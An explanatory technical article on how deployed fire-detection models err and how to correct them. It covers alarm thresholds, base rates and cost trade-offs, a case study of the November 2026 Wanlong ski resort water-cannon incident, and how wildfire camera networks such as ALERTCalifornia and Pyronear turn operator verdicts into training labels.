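# Correcting a deployed fire-detection model after a known misclassification

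## How a fire-detection model reaches a wrong answer, and where it can be corrected

A fire-detection model is a computer program that estimates whether images or heat readings show a fire. Fire agencies and power companies use these models with mountain-top cameras, satellite operators with infrared images, and factories with patrol robots and fixed cameras. Most are neural networks, which learn to distinguish fires from harmless scenes from thousands of examples instead of following written rules. Anyone who deploys one will eventually find an error, such as an alarm over a bank of fog or no alarm while smoke rises in view of the camera. Correcting the system then means recording what happened, finding the cause, changing something, and showing that the change removed the error without making the model miss real fires. The last step is the hard one because many of the easy ways to reduce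 false alarms also make the model miss more fires.

False alarms burdened fire services long before neural networks. MHCLG, the ministry responsible for fire services, reports in *Fire and rescue incident statistics, year ending September 2025* (2026) that crews in England attended 251,479 fire false alarms and 177,219 fires that year. Alarms and other fire equipment caused 169,717 of the false alarms. Presumably most of that equipment was ordinary smoke and heat detectors.

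### From a frame or a heat reading to an alarm

*FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (Dewangan, Pande and colleagues, 2021) describes SmokeyNet, a smoke detector for fixed cameras in Southern California that follows a fairly typical sequence of steps. The software shrinks the frame and cuts off a strip of sky, where clouds would cause false alarms. It divides the rest into 45 overlapping tiles, since a young plume may fill only a tiny part of the picture. One network turns each tile into a list of numbers describing what is in it. Another compares the tile with the same tile in the previous frame, about a minute earlier, because smoke moves. A third combines all the tiles, and a final layer reduces the result to one score between 0 and 1. If the score passes 0.5, the system reports smoke.

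Many cheaper systems use an object detector, a network that draws boxes around suspected flames or smoke and gives each box a confidence score. A rule must then combine these into one score for the frame. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (Sandireddy, 2026) compared three such rules. Suppose a frame has boxes at 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Taking the highest box gives a score of 0.3. A "noisy-OR" rule, which lets weak signs add up, gives 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.61. With the threshold at 0.5, only the noisy-OR rule raises an alarm, even though the network and the picture are the same. The third rule ignores boxes smaller than a thousandth of the image as noise, but some of those boxes were small, distant fires.

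Detecting fire from heat data can be simpler. The industrial robot in *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) stores a normal temperature for each spot it inspects and raises an alert when a reading is more than 15 °C above that temperature. Older satellite methods likewise compare a pixel with its background, then apply further tests to rule out reflections and hot ground. The newer system in *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) runs a neural network aboard nine satellites of the company OroraTech. The network scores each pixel, which covers about 200 metres of ground, and a threshold again separates fire from no fire.

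A wrong answer can start anywhere along this chain. Sunlight glinting off a surface can produce the same infrared signal as a weak fire, so the data can be ambiguous before the network runs. The review *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures* (Baydemir, 2026) lists mistaking hot surfaces for fire among the ways wildfire sensing fails. In tests, SmokeyNet never detected one fire because its smoke rose directly behind a transmission tower. The highest-scoring false alarms in Sandireddy's tests included a foggy forest, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp in a bedroom.

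The labels used to score a model can also be wrong. One of Sandireddy's "missed" images was labelled as smoke but showed a plume from a power plant's cooling towers. Some of the apparent false alarms from hillside cameras may have been distant smoke that nobody had labelled.

### Counting the errors

A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when no fire needs a response. A *missed fire* is a real fire within the detector's view that did not set off an alarm. *Recall* is the share of real fires that the system detects, and *precision* is the share of alarms that are real fires.

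The counts below are for a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of fires and raises an alarm on 1% of harmless frames. For simplicity, each frame with fire counts as a separate fire.

| Frames | Alarm | No alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test set, 1,000 with fire | 900 | 100 |
| Test set, 1,000 harmless | 10 | 990 |
| In service, 100 with fire | 90 | 10 |
| In service, 99,900 harmless | 999 | 98,901 |

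On the test set, recall is 900 / 1,000, or 90%, and precision is 900 / 910, or 98.9%. In service, recall is still 90%, but precision is 90 / 1,089, a little over 8%. Eleven of every twelve alarms are false. The detector is exactly as good as it was; the difference is the base rate, the share of frames that show a fire at all, which fell from one in two to one in a thousand. In general, with recall r, false-alarm rate f and base rate b:

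precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

To make even half of its alarms real, this detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.09%.

The same arithmetic applies to real systems. About half the images in SmokeyNet's data show smoke, and Dewangan and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a mixture may raise more false alarms in real use. They also describe an earlier model with a reported test accuracy of 91%. Over nine days on 65 cameras, only 21% of its notifications showed real fires. The rarity of fires was probably not the only reason, since the model's test images came from the same video sequences as its training images. Fire is even rarer in satellite images. It made up about 0.011% of the usable pixels in the test data of Rötzer and colleagues, so a network that found every fire pixel and wrongly flagged one harmless pixel in ten thousand would still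 be wrong about nearly half the pixels it flagged.

A *nuisance alarm* is a false alarm in which the detector correctly sensed heat, smoke or flame, but from a harmless source such as a grill. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fire & Life Safety*, the US fire-alarm code NFPA 72 classifies nuisance alarms as "unwanted alarms". A detector that mistakes fog for smoke raises a false alarm, but not a nuisance alarm in this sense. The distinction matters because the detector by the grill correctly sensed a flame, and training it to ignore that flame risks training it to ignore others.

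### What each error costs

A threshold expresses a judgement about which error is worse. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the standard way to derive it. Assume that the score p is *calibrated*, meaning that among all frames with a score of 0.2, one in five really shows a fire. Let a false alarm cost C_false and a missed fire C_miss, and let correct decisions cost nothing. An alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Silence is wrong with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

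(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss

and collecting the terms in p gives the rule:

alarm when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The costs need not be money, but Elkan insists on measuring them all from the same baseline. Correct decisions can have costs too, since a crew sent to a real fire still has to drive there. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study of heart-rhythm detection, accounts for this by subtracting the cost of the correct decision from the cost of each error.

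If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 99, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. For a frame with a score of 0.05, the expected loss is 0.95 with an alarm and 4.95 without one, so raising the alarm is right, even though 19 out of 20 such alarms will be false. One known false alarm therefore does not prove that the threshold is badly set, because a sensible threshold can also produce false alarms.

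Suppose a hillside lamp with a score of 0.30 keeps setting off this system, and a technician raises the threshold to 0.31 to stop the false alarms. The system will then also miss every real fire that scores between 0.01 and 0.31. If a season brings 1,000 frames in that range with an average score of 0.05, 50 of them show fires. Before the change, false alarms in that range caused a loss of 950 units. Afterwards, missed fires cause a loss of 50 × 99, or 4,950 units.

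Sandireddy measured this trade-off on a public detector with 4,306 test images. Raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.5 cut false alarms from 2.4% to 0.7% of harmless images but raised misses from 4.3% to 17.3% of images with fire or smoke. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a false alarm, the higher threshold is worse when more than about one frame in 760 shows a fire. If fires are rarer than that, it is better, because the lower false-alarm rate applies to so many harmless frames.

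This does not conflict with a threshold of 0.01, because the detector's 0.5 is not a calibrated probability. Elkan also shows how to adjust a probability when the base rate changes. If a model's scores are calibrated on data that is half fire, but only one frame in a thousand shows fire in service, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a real probability of about 0.009, which is below the 0.01 threshold. This assumes that fires and harmless scenes themselves look the same in both settings, which is optimistic. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that calibration lets an operator work out how to move the threshold when costs or base rates change.

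Without it, a threshold copied from one model to another means little. At the same threshold of 0.5, Sandireddy's two detectors missed 17.3% and 8.4% of the images with fire or smoke. Fitting the threshold to past errors can also be unreliable, because when one error is weighted far more heavily than the other, the fit may rest on very few cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested models that either act on their own or pass an item to a human reviewer. With one error weighted 100 times as heavily as the other, a fitted threshold gave one model a loss of 0.90 per item on new data, against 0.59 for the threshold from the formula.

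If a team can't agree on the costs, it can set a tolerable miss rate instead. Sandireddy's procedure takes a set of images with known fires, sorts them by score, and sets the threshold just low enough to catch the desired share. False alarms ranged from 1.2% to 3.0% with a target of 5% misses, and from 6.7% to 21.9% with a target of 1%. The target held only on average. At 5%, both detectors still missed more than 8% of the images that showed smoke without flames, which is often how a wildfire first appears.

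The cost rule treats every false alarm as equally harmful, but the hundredth in a week may do far more harm than the first because people stop looking. Falko Kuester, who helps lead California's camera network, told the American Society of Civil Engineers in 2024 that the system errs on the side of caution but would lose its value by "crying wolf too much". Fire agencies' demands ranged from seeing every anomaly to keeping the false-positive rate under 10%.

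*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) eases the dilemma by adding a third option to the rule, manual review at a fixed cost. If a review costs a tenth as much as a false alarm, and a miss still costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the expected cost is lowest when the system dismisses frames that score below about 0.001, sends an alarm automatically above 0.9, and refers everything in between to a person. The derivation assumes that this person never errs, which is unrealistic for someone watching hazy hillsides for a whole shift.

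### Six steps and four places to intervene

A correction runs through six steps.

1. Report: whoever notices the error saves the frame or signal with its score, the threshold and the model version.
2. Diagnose: an engineer works out where between the sensor and the alarm the wrong answer arose.
3. Change: the team alters the part responsible, preferably one thing at a time.
4. Test: the team runs the changed system on the known error, on close variants of it and on real fires, using images that played no part in the change.
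5. Release: an authorised person puts the new version into service and keeps the old one ready.
6. Watch: operators go on counting both false alarms and missed fires, because no test set holds everything a camera will meet.

The team can correct the error in four ways. It can change the surroundings, for instance by shading a lamp or moving a detector. FacilitiesNet's *Rules Regarding Nuisance Fire Alarms* traces some nuisance alarms to a change in a building's environment or operation, and this approach suits those. The team can also move the threshold, either for every camera or, as one wildfire project did, according to each camera's recent scores at that time of day. It can change the model, usually by retraining it with the misclassified scene added as a "no fire" example, known as a hard negative. Or it can have a person or another program check each of the model's alarms before anyone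 acts on it.

Which of these corrections can work depends on the error. In the worst misses in Sandireddy's tests, the detector drew no box and the score was 0.00, so no usable threshold would have caught them. A second check that examines only alarms would not have received them either. Correcting such misses requires changing the model or the surroundings, and for smoke behind a transmission tower, probably only a camera somewhere else would help. Retraining can also fail to correct errors caused by sun glint if glint and fire look alike in the one infrared band the network receives. Rötzer and colleagues suggest adding more bands or information about the sun's angle.

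## Finding the cause first: the water cannon at Wanlong ski resort, November 2026

At about noon on 19 November 2026, an automatic water cannon began spraying in the restaurant area of Wanlong, a ski resort in Hebei province in northern China. These cannons are motorised nozzles that search for a fire, aim at it and open their own valves. The water landed around a barbecue stall's sign with a picture of burning charcoal on it. Several people posted videos, and many viewers concluded that an AI had mistaken the picture for fire. A day later, the same explanation was appearing abroad, for instance in TMZ's *Chinese A.I. Fire Detector Tries to Put Out Fake Fire* (2026).

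The fullest account is *河北万龙滑雪场餐厅一喷淋意外启动* (2026), from the Nanjing newspaper 扬子晚报 (Yangtse Evening Post). A visitor told its reporter that she had ordered a lamb skewer at the stall and the water came soon after the skewer went on the grill. Staff shut the cannon off, put up barriers and mopped the floor, and the area reopened after about 20 minutes. Nobody was hurt. A person at the resort said an internal check found that the system had sensed the heat of a charcoal stove behind the sign and started as designed. Staff then changed the angle of the stove.

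The incident was a model error if the viewers were right, but a nuisance alarm if the resort was right and the heat was real but came from a harmless source. The two cases look identical on video but need different repairs.

### The evidence for each explanation

The resort blamed the cooking from the start. In *一滑雪场餐饮区消防水炮意外喷水，雪场称系后厨烧烤触发*, a short Beijing News item published at 16:36 the same afternoon, 苗 (2026) quoted an employee who said that the barbecue in the back kitchen had set off the cannon and that the water had gone mainly towards the kitchen. One person who posted a video partly agreed, saying that the cannon started when the stall's griddle did and only afterwards seemed to aim at the picture. Nobody has explained the discrepancy between a griddle and a charcoal stove, but both accounts link the water to the start of cooking.

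This timing is probably the best evidence for the stove. The sign had presumably hung there for some time without getting wet, and the change at noon was the heat. If the picture could set off the cannon by itself, it should have done so earlier, unless someone had just put up the sign, switched on a light inside it, or switched the cannon to automatic.

The other evidence is weaker. *多方回应消防水炮误喷假火招牌 AI识别引热议* (2026), which the Chinese news portal 中华网 reposted from another site, mentions videos from other angles that show a smoking grill behind the sign and the nozzle swinging up and down. But hardly anyone disputes that there was a grill, and a swinging nozzle fits either explanation.

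The fire service's view is known only secondhand. *滑雪場消防水炮啟動 炭爐熱源觸發非AI誤判* (2026), from the US edition of the newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), attributes an explanation to both the resort and the Chongli district fire brigade. The cannon reportedly uses "visual + infrared" double detection, the stove's flames and heat set it off, and the spray happened to cover the sign. The article names no spokesperson and quotes no document. Antipov writes in *Весь интернет решил, что ИИ принял картинку за огонь* (2026) that the resort did not specify the type of sensor or how it detects heat.

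The reported explanation also doesn't rule out a model error as fully as it seems to. A cannon that uses vision as well as infrared has a component that could have misclassified the picture. The word "visual" is ambiguous too. *《图像型火灾探测器》（报批稿）编制说明* (2025), drafting notes from China's National Fire and Rescue Administration (国家消防救援局), includes devices that detect flames, smoke or heat sources among "image-type" detectors. A thermal camera would therefore count as an image detector, but it would register a printed flame as a flat surface at about room temperature.

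### How a cannon decides to spray

The draft revision of the product standard for these cannons, 国家消防救援局's *自动跟踪定位射流灭火系统* (2025), divides their sensors into two groups. Any one *start* sensor can activate the cannon and make it search for a fire. *Locating* sensors then find the fire, and at least two types of them must respond before the cannon sprays. Each group must contain at least two types of sensor, such as ultraviolet sensors, infrared sensors, ordinary cameras or thermal cameras.

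The drafters explain in 国家消防救援局's *《自动跟踪定位射流灭火系统》（报批稿）编制说明* (2025) that they added this rule to reduce false alarms and mistaken spraying. They tried an ultraviolet and an infrared detector on three sources:

| Source | Ultraviolet | Infrared | Both required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric welding | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| Oil fire | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Wood fire | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |

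In another trial, testers lit a fire 50 metres from a cannon and covered the sensor that confirms the target. The cannon activated within a second and located the fire after 15 seconds, but never opened its valve. With the sensor uncovered, water flowed after 18 seconds.

The rule prevents false detections from a source that only one kind of sensor registers as fire, such as a welding arc. It would also prevent them from a printed flame on a blank wall, if the second sensor measures heat. A barbecue is a harder case because it is a fire. The drafters didn't test one, but burning charcoal with fat dripping onto it is surely more like their wood fire than their welding arc.

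The two-stage design also allows a third explanation, in which both sides are partly right. Heat from the stove activates the cannon. A camera then detects the printed flames, an infrared sensor detects the stove just behind them, and both place the fire in roughly the same direction. The valve opens, even though the camera has mistaken a picture for fire. This sequence fits the video poster's description well, and it also fits the resort's version, since the sign stood in front of the stove.

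None of this shows what was installed at Wanlong. The drafters' comparison with the 2010 edition lists no earlier counterpart to the two-sensor rule, so a cannon built to the older product standard may not have had this cross-check. A cannon can also have a camera without software that checks the images for flames. Guangtai, a Chinese manufacturer, sells a model that detects fire by infrared and ultraviolet and uses video only to let a person confirm the fire and aim by hand, so a photograph of charcoal could not set it off.

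Certification wouldn't settle the matter either. The draft's light-interference test exposes the sensors to LED bulbs and LED tubes, each flashed ten times from two metres away. It doesn't include pictures of fire or a hot stove. The 2010 test used incandescent bulbs, which give off far more infrared than LEDs, so the new test may well be easier for infrared sensors to pass.

The resort's claim that the cannon "worked as designed" also depends on what its infrared sensor detected. *《点型火焰探测器》（征求意见稿）编制说明* (2023), the drafting notes for a different standard from China's Ministry of Emergency Management (应急管理部), require flame detectors to tell flames from background radiation, including that of hot objects and lamps. If the sensor was meant to find flames and instead responded to glowing charcoal, it made an error. If it responded to flames above the charcoal, the resort's claim is fair, though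 it's then odd that anyone put a barbecue in the sensor's view.

The stove probably triggered the water cannon. It is unclear whether the picture helped to aim it, and the resort's denial is based on an internal check whose data it has not published.

### What each diagnosis would change

Suppose first that the camera misread the picture and the stove played no part. The engineers would then collect images of the sign and other printed flames, at different distances and in different light, and add them to the training data as hard negatives. They could also have the model compare successive frames, since printed flames don't flicker. They would have to ask why the cross-check didn't catch the error. If the cannon had no second type of sensor, adding one would protect against posters that aren't represented in the training data.

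If the stove was the trigger, retraining the camera model on pictures of the sign would not change an infrared sensor, and cooking could set off the cannon again. Retraining could also do harm, because the obvious images to use are the ones from the incident, and those may show real burning charcoal beside the printed flames. If someone labels the whole frame "no fire", training lowers the score for everything in it, including the real flames and the smoke. The model may then give low scores to real flames near a sign or at a food stall. It would be safer to label the printed flames as a picture and the real ones as flames, and have another part of the system decide whether flames on a grill need water.

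Raising the infrared threshold would stop the alarm, but the detector could then miss larger fires farther away. Radiation from a small source weakens with the square of the distance, so a stove 10 metres away produces as strong a signal as a fire 25 times as powerful at 50 metres. A threshold just above the stove's signal would therefore miss that fire, although under the draft, a cannon that delivers 30 litres a second should protect a radius of at least 50 metres.

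In the mixed case, either repair might stop the water, because the cannon fires only when two sensors agree. The team would see the problem disappear and might well credit the wrong diagnosis. The other fault would remain and could contribute to another false alarm with a different sign or stove.

### What turning the stove does to a real grill fire

Wanlong's correction changes the surroundings and leaves the model and the threshold alone, so detection elsewhere in the hall should stay the same. It is also quick, and staff can undo it.

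Turning a stove can only help by changing what the sensors receive from it. If the new angle hides the glowing charcoal from the cannon, it may also hide the first minutes of a real fire there, when burning fat spreads from the grill to the counter. The cannon would respond only once the flames rose into view, and the delay would not count as a missed fire because the fire began out of view. A correction like this can therefore improve the recorded performance while leaving one of the most likely places for a fire less well protected.

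That may be acceptable if something else covers the grill, such as a heat detector above it, an extinguishing system in the hood, or a cook with an extinguisher. Another option is to keep the stove in view, have a staff member confirm any alarm from that spot during cooking hours, and switch automatic spraying back on when the kitchen closes. This depends on someone being there and paying attention.

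Two checks would show whether the new position works. With the water valve shut, staff could run the grill as hard as on the busiest day and see whether the cannon activates. A fire technician could then light a small controlled test fire at the stall to see whether the cannon still responds to a real fire. None of the press accounts mentions either check, and they disagree about the purpose of the change. The Nanjing paper 扬子晚报 says it was to prevent similar incidents, while 星島日報 says it was to avoid another visual misunderstanding. Putting the stove in plain sight would achieve the second aim even if the cannon kept spraying it.

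### What the incident record needs to hold

Most of this dispute could have been settled with data that the cannon's electronics must have handled, at least briefly.

| Item in the record | What it would settle at Wanlong |
| --- | --- |
| Raw sensor data, from a few minutes before the start | Whether infrared rose as the grill heated up, and what the camera saw |
| Score or signal level from each sensor | Which sensor woke the cannon, and whether the printed flames scored as fire |
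| Thresholds, and the rule for combining sensors | Whether the picture or the stove could have opened the valve alone |
| Model and software version | Whether engineers can rerun the same images through the same model |
| Site layout, with positions, angles and photographs | Whether the cannon could see the stove past the sign |
| Time of each step, on one clock | Whether the cooking, the first detection and the water came in the order described |

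The draft standard covers part of this. It requires at least 24 hours of video, stored records of alarms and valve movements, and a clock that drifts by no more than 30 seconds a day. The model code on the nameplate would also show which types of sensor a cannon uses, and that alone would have answered the question the resort left open. The draft does not require scores, thresholds or the software version. The 2010 edition already had the video requirement, but a system that keeps only the minimum could have overwritten the footage by noon on 20 November, while the story was still spreading, so someone has to save the recording on the day of the incident. Building codes also require log books and investigations, but an entry reading "false alarm, restaurant" would not have helped here.

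Even without stored scores, a simple experiment could show whether the cannon responded to the picture on the sign, the stove, or the two together. With the valve shut, staff would try the cannon several times with the stove cold and the sign in view, and then with the stove lit and a plain sheet over the printed side of the sign. If the cannon locates a target in the first case, the picture is enough by itself. If it locates one in the second, the stove is enough. If it locates one only when the stove is lit and the picture is visible, the two acted together. The stove must be exactly where it stood at noon, so staff should photograph and measure the stall before they turn anything.

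## From an operator's verdict to a training label: ALERTCalifornia and Pyronear

The Wanlong cannon produced one disputed alarm, but a network of wildfire cameras produces doubtful ones every day, and an operator has to decide quickly whether each is real. That decision, the *verdict*, determines whether a crew sets out. It also pairs a picture with an answer, as training data does, but a training *label*, the checked answer that a model learns from, has to be more reliable than a quick verdict and sometimes answers a different question.

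### What an ALERTCalifornia operator sees

ALERTCalifornia is a network of rotating cameras that the University of California San Diego runs with fire agencies, mainly CAL FIRE, the state's forestry and fire department. CAL FIRE's *Technological Innovation and Workforce Expansion* reports that the network has more than 1,300 cameras. They supply over 7 million images a day, according to *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026), a Microsoft article. Microsoft helps fund the network and develop its software.

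When the software detects something like smoke, it draws a small red rectangle around it and shows the certainty of the detection as a percentage. The operator then confirms or rejects the alarm. AFP's *California firefighters use AI to battle wildfires* (2023) lists the causes of false alarms in the software's first summer: dust from tractors, insects in front of the camera, a bit of fog, and the shadows of passing clouds. Gulf News' *Platform relies on 1,038 cameras put up by public agencies* (2023) adds smoky truck exhaust. It also describes a slower check, in which a CAL FIRE specialist goes through recorded video of supposed fires and answers yes or no. In March 2026, analysts for a similar system in Arizona still had to rule out clouds and dust, as Pineda and Peterson (2026) report in *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI*.

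The operator may be judging a better image than the model had. Scott Slumpff, a CAL FIRE battalion chief, told CBS News about a camera that had finished its rotation, stopped at an anomaly and zoomed in before he confirmed the fire. A verdict based on a close-up may not be the right label for the wide frame that the model scored, where the same smoke may be only a few grey pixels. Training on such verdicts therefore requires keeping both images.

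Few details are known about how ALERTCalifornia uses the verdicts. AFP reports that corrections from specialists help the AI improve, and Neal Driscoll, the network's founder, told Pineda and Peterson much the same in 2026. Falko Kuester told the American Society of Civil Engineers that an expert "labels" what the software picks out. None of them explains whether a click becomes a label directly, whether a second person checks it, or what happens to a verdict that later turns out to be wrong. According to ALERTCalifornia's trial announcement, only authorised and trained users have access, and the original model was trained on recorded camera data.

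The public performance figures don't include a false-alarm rate or recall. CAL FIRE credits the cameras with alerting it to 3,600 fires, more than half of them before the first 911 call, but the period this covers is unclear. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Camera Network Expands Wildfire Detection Across California*, which relays information from the camera maker Axis, reports that the network supported the response to about 3,600 incidents in 2025 alone, though supporting a response is not the same as detecting a fire. Earlier figures are lower. The California Governor's Office, in *ICYMI* (2023), counted 77 fires identified before any 911 call in the first two months, and Driscoll estimated at the time that the system beat 911 calls about 40% of the time.

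All of these figures describe fires that the system is known to have found or helped with, so a fire that the software missed doesn't lower any of them. The same is true of the early result in UC San Diego's *New Collaboration Expands Capabilities and Enhances Natural Disaster Resilience*, where newer software developed with Microsoft detected fires up to 10 to 30 minutes sooner than the existing platform. Driscoll's statement that human checks keep false positives low presumably refers to the alerts that reach fire crews, not those that reach the operators. At 7 million images a day, one wrong flag per 100,000 images would give the operators 70 false alarms a day.

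### One alarm through Pyronear's annotation tools

Pyronear, a French non-profit, does much the same job on a smaller scale and publishes its tools. Pyronear explains in the guide to its research code that its cameras, mounted on antenna towers, take a picture every 30 seconds. A small computer at each tower runs an object detector and sends frames with possible smoke to a server, where another model checks them as a sequence.

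Pyronear's *pyro-annotator* software turns these alarms into training data. Its instructions use the example of a sequence from the Croix-Augas camera, recorded with the fire service of the Seine-et-Marne department at 16:38 on 2 August 2025. A sequence like this goes through five steps.

1. Import: an administrator copies the alarm's frames from the live platform into the annotation database. New data can enter only this way.
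2. Sequence annotation: an annotator looks at the whole series and records whether it shows wildfire smoke, some other smoke or a false positive.
3. Boxes: if there is smoke, a deliberately sensitive detector fills in missing boxes wherever its score reaches 0.01. A reviewer checks the result frame by frame in FiftyOne, a program for inspecting image data.
4. False-positive review: if the annotator found no smoke, a reviewer goes through the frames again and tags any that show a missed fire with the word "issue". A tagged sequence goes back for manual annotation. An untagged one enters the dataset with empty labels, ready for use as a hard negative.
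5. Export: the software writes out the images and boxes, sorted if required into wildfire, other smoke and false positives.

The separate false-positive review is probably the most useful part, because it helps keep real fires from entering the training data as "no fire". For example, it can catch a real plume at one end of the frame when the alarm was over a fog bank at the other. Pyronear has since added an import tool that splits an alarm with several detected objects into one sequence per object. It also shows the other objects' boxes, so annotators can judge whether smoke went unnoticed.

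The annotator also reviews the frames from scratch, without relying on the decision of the firefighter on duty and with no crew waiting for an answer.

### How good the labels are

*Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection* (Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues, 2024) describes how Pyronear's volunteers labelled an earlier dataset. Each volunteer got a batch of 150 images, meant to take less than 15 minutes, or under six seconds an image, which was short enough for a train journey. To compensate for the speed, five people annotated each of these images, so 120,000 annotations yielded only 24,000 labelled images. The full dataset has around 150,000 annotations on 50,000 images, an average of three per image. These totals would fit if the 24,800 images that the team took from the public FIgLib collection had one annotator each.

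The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for luck:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when smoke is rare. Two people who each mark a random 5% of images as smoke will agree on 90.5% of them, mostly on "no smoke", and still have an alpha of about 0. Lostanlen and colleagues used alpha to measure agreement on whether each image showed fire and called the value "satisfying", but gave no number. Even a high alpha would only show that the annotators were consistent, since all five could mistake the same fog for smoke.

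They were stricter about separating training and test data. They put all images of a given fire in the same part, because frames taken a minute apart are nearly identical, and training on one makes the next easier to classify. They couldn't ensure this with two older datasets, where the same fire appeared under different file names. A model trained on one of these, Nemo, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 86.8% on Nemo's own test images but averaged 60.2% over six test sets. A model trained on Pyronear's data scored 60.1% on Pyronear's own test images and averaged 63.9% over the six sets. Lostanlen and colleagues attribute much of Nemo's higher score on its own test images to the same fires appearing in both training and test data, though they accept that the size of the plumes in the images also contributed.

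Training and test images can show the same places even when they come from different fires. If a hillside lamp keeps causing false alarms, it can appear in both sets, and the model may pass the test by learning that one hillside. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (2023) avoids this overlap with a dataset whose test videos all come from regions absent from the training data. That makes it a better test of whether a correction works elsewhere, but less useful for checking whether it works at the camera that produced the false alarm.

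The latest version of Pyronear's dataset, from June 2026, has 640 fires, up from 400, and adds Chile to its coverage of France, Spain and the United States (Lostanlen, Isla and colleagues, 2026, *A Real-World Benchmark for Early Wildfire Detection Using Sequential Data*). The F1 score on it is about 70%, up from about 60%, but the data changed too, so this doesn't show that the detector improved by ten points.

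Checking every image five times took a lot of work, and the 2024 paper announced a move towards semi-automatic annotation with fewer people per image. Automatic annotation can introduce errors of its own, as it did in another Pyronear dataset, Pyro-SDIS. Pyronear warned in *Pyro-SDIS Dataset* that the pre-release version might contain annotation errors. A corrected edition on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists smoke that the annotators had missed, fog labelled as smoke, contradictory labels on neighbouring frames, and duplicate or misplaced boxes from an automatic outlining tool. The 4,099 validation images, which developers use to compare models, were as faulty as the training images and needed hundreds of changes.

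The editors of that edition were promoting their own labelling software, and Voxel51's *How Good Is Your Ground Truth?* (2026), which audits the same dataset, was presumably doing the same. Even so, a model that detects an unlabelled plume is marked down for a false alarm, and the team may choose a worse model that misses it. Lostanlen and colleagues also found missing labels in an older public dataset, where their detector put boxes on smoke before the official labels began.

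### Verdicts cover only what the model flagged

Operators give a verdict on every alarm, but a missed fire gets none because it triggers no alarm. With this *one-sided feedback*, a team can calculate precision but not recall.

Suppose 200 fires a year start in view of a camera network. In the first year the model raises 800 alarms, of which 160 are real. The team retrains it on the operators' verdicts, with the 640 false alarms as hard negatives. Many of these false alarms show thin grey haze, so the new model gives lower scores to thin grey shapes, including some young smoke plumes.

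| | Before retraining | After retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed fires | 160 | 140 |
| False alarms | 640 | 210 |
| Precision | 20% | 40% |
| Missed fires (unknown to the team) | 40 | 60 |
| Recall (unknown to the team) | 80% | 70% |

The operators have less than half as many alarms to check, and the share that are real has doubled. The drop from 160 to 140 confirmed fires could reflect a quieter season, because with recall still at 80%, a year with 175 fires in view would also have given 140. The operators' verdicts would be the same whether there were fewer fires or the model missed more of them.

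Running the first year's 160 confirmed fires through the new model may not reveal the problem. If the model was trained on them, it will probably still detect them. If the team held some back, the test is fairer, but it includes only fires that the old model could detect. The 40 it missed are absent, and they are likely to be the faint or distant ones that are hardest for the new model to detect. Worse, a team that assumes all unflagged footage is free of fire and trains on it will add those 40 fires to the training data with the label "no fire".

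Pyronear's dataset has some of this bias despite the careful annotation. To collect images from about 130 public cameras, the team ran an existing model over the daylight frames and kept those that scored above 0.2, along with the 15 minutes before and after each one. The extra frames can include the first wisps of smoke that the model missed before it responded, but they don't help with a fire that never reached 0.2. That cut-off was also fairly high. Lostanlen and colleagues later found that the best alarm thresholds on their datasets were between 0.04 and 0.19, although those came from different models, whose scores aren't directly comparable.

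### Looking for the missed fires

One remedy is to start from the fires instead of the alarms, using emergency calls and official fire records to find the cameras that faced each fire, then reviewing their stored footage. Researchers have built training sets this way. According to Lostanlen and colleagues, the Fuego project picked its images from archived camera footage using CAL FIRE's historical records. FIgLib, the collection Dewangan and colleagues used for SmokeyNet, covers 315 fires, typically from 40 minutes before the start to 40 minutes after, whether or not any model would have flagged them.

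It is hard to decide which fires a camera should have detected. *Rapid drone-based wildfire detection at a fraction of current prevention spending* (2026) compared the locations of 817 California fires from 2024 with those of ALERTCalifornia's cameras. Of these fires, 49.8% (about 407) started within 10 kilometres of a camera and 92.8% (about 758) within 32 kilometres. If a system had detected 350 of them, its recall would be 86% using the 10-kilometre radius and 46% using the 32-kilometre radius. Neither radius is right everywhere, because a ridge can hide a fire two kilometres away and a tall plume can be visible from forty, so someone has to check the footage for each fire.

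The records are also incomplete. Brent Pascua, a CAL FIRE battalion chief, told Pineda and Peterson that crews had sometimes put out fires that nobody reported to 911. If the camera misses such a fire and it burns out by itself, there is no call to match. Finding a missed fire also requires saved footage. ALERTCalifornia has petabytes of it, but Pyronear's towers apparently send the server only frames with possible smoke, so unless the towers keep the rest, there is nothing to search after a missed fire.

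Another remedy is to sample footage that the model didn't flag, but random sampling finds very little. If ALERTCalifornia's software misses two fires a day and each appears in 50 images, 100 of the day's 7 million images contain missed smoke. A person who checks 1,000 random images a day would find one about every 70 days. Sampling from hot, windy afternoons or from cameras near recorded fires makes more sense, but it gives a biased estimate of overall recall unless the team corrects for how it chose the images.

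Another AI model might be able to review the frames. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 112 frames with wildfire smoke. The models detected the smoke in 51% to 64% of cases from the single frame, and in 55% to 74% when they also had an earlier frame from the same camera. The test excluded the first three minutes after a plume became visible, when smoke is faintest. A second look that found half of the missed fires would be well worth having.

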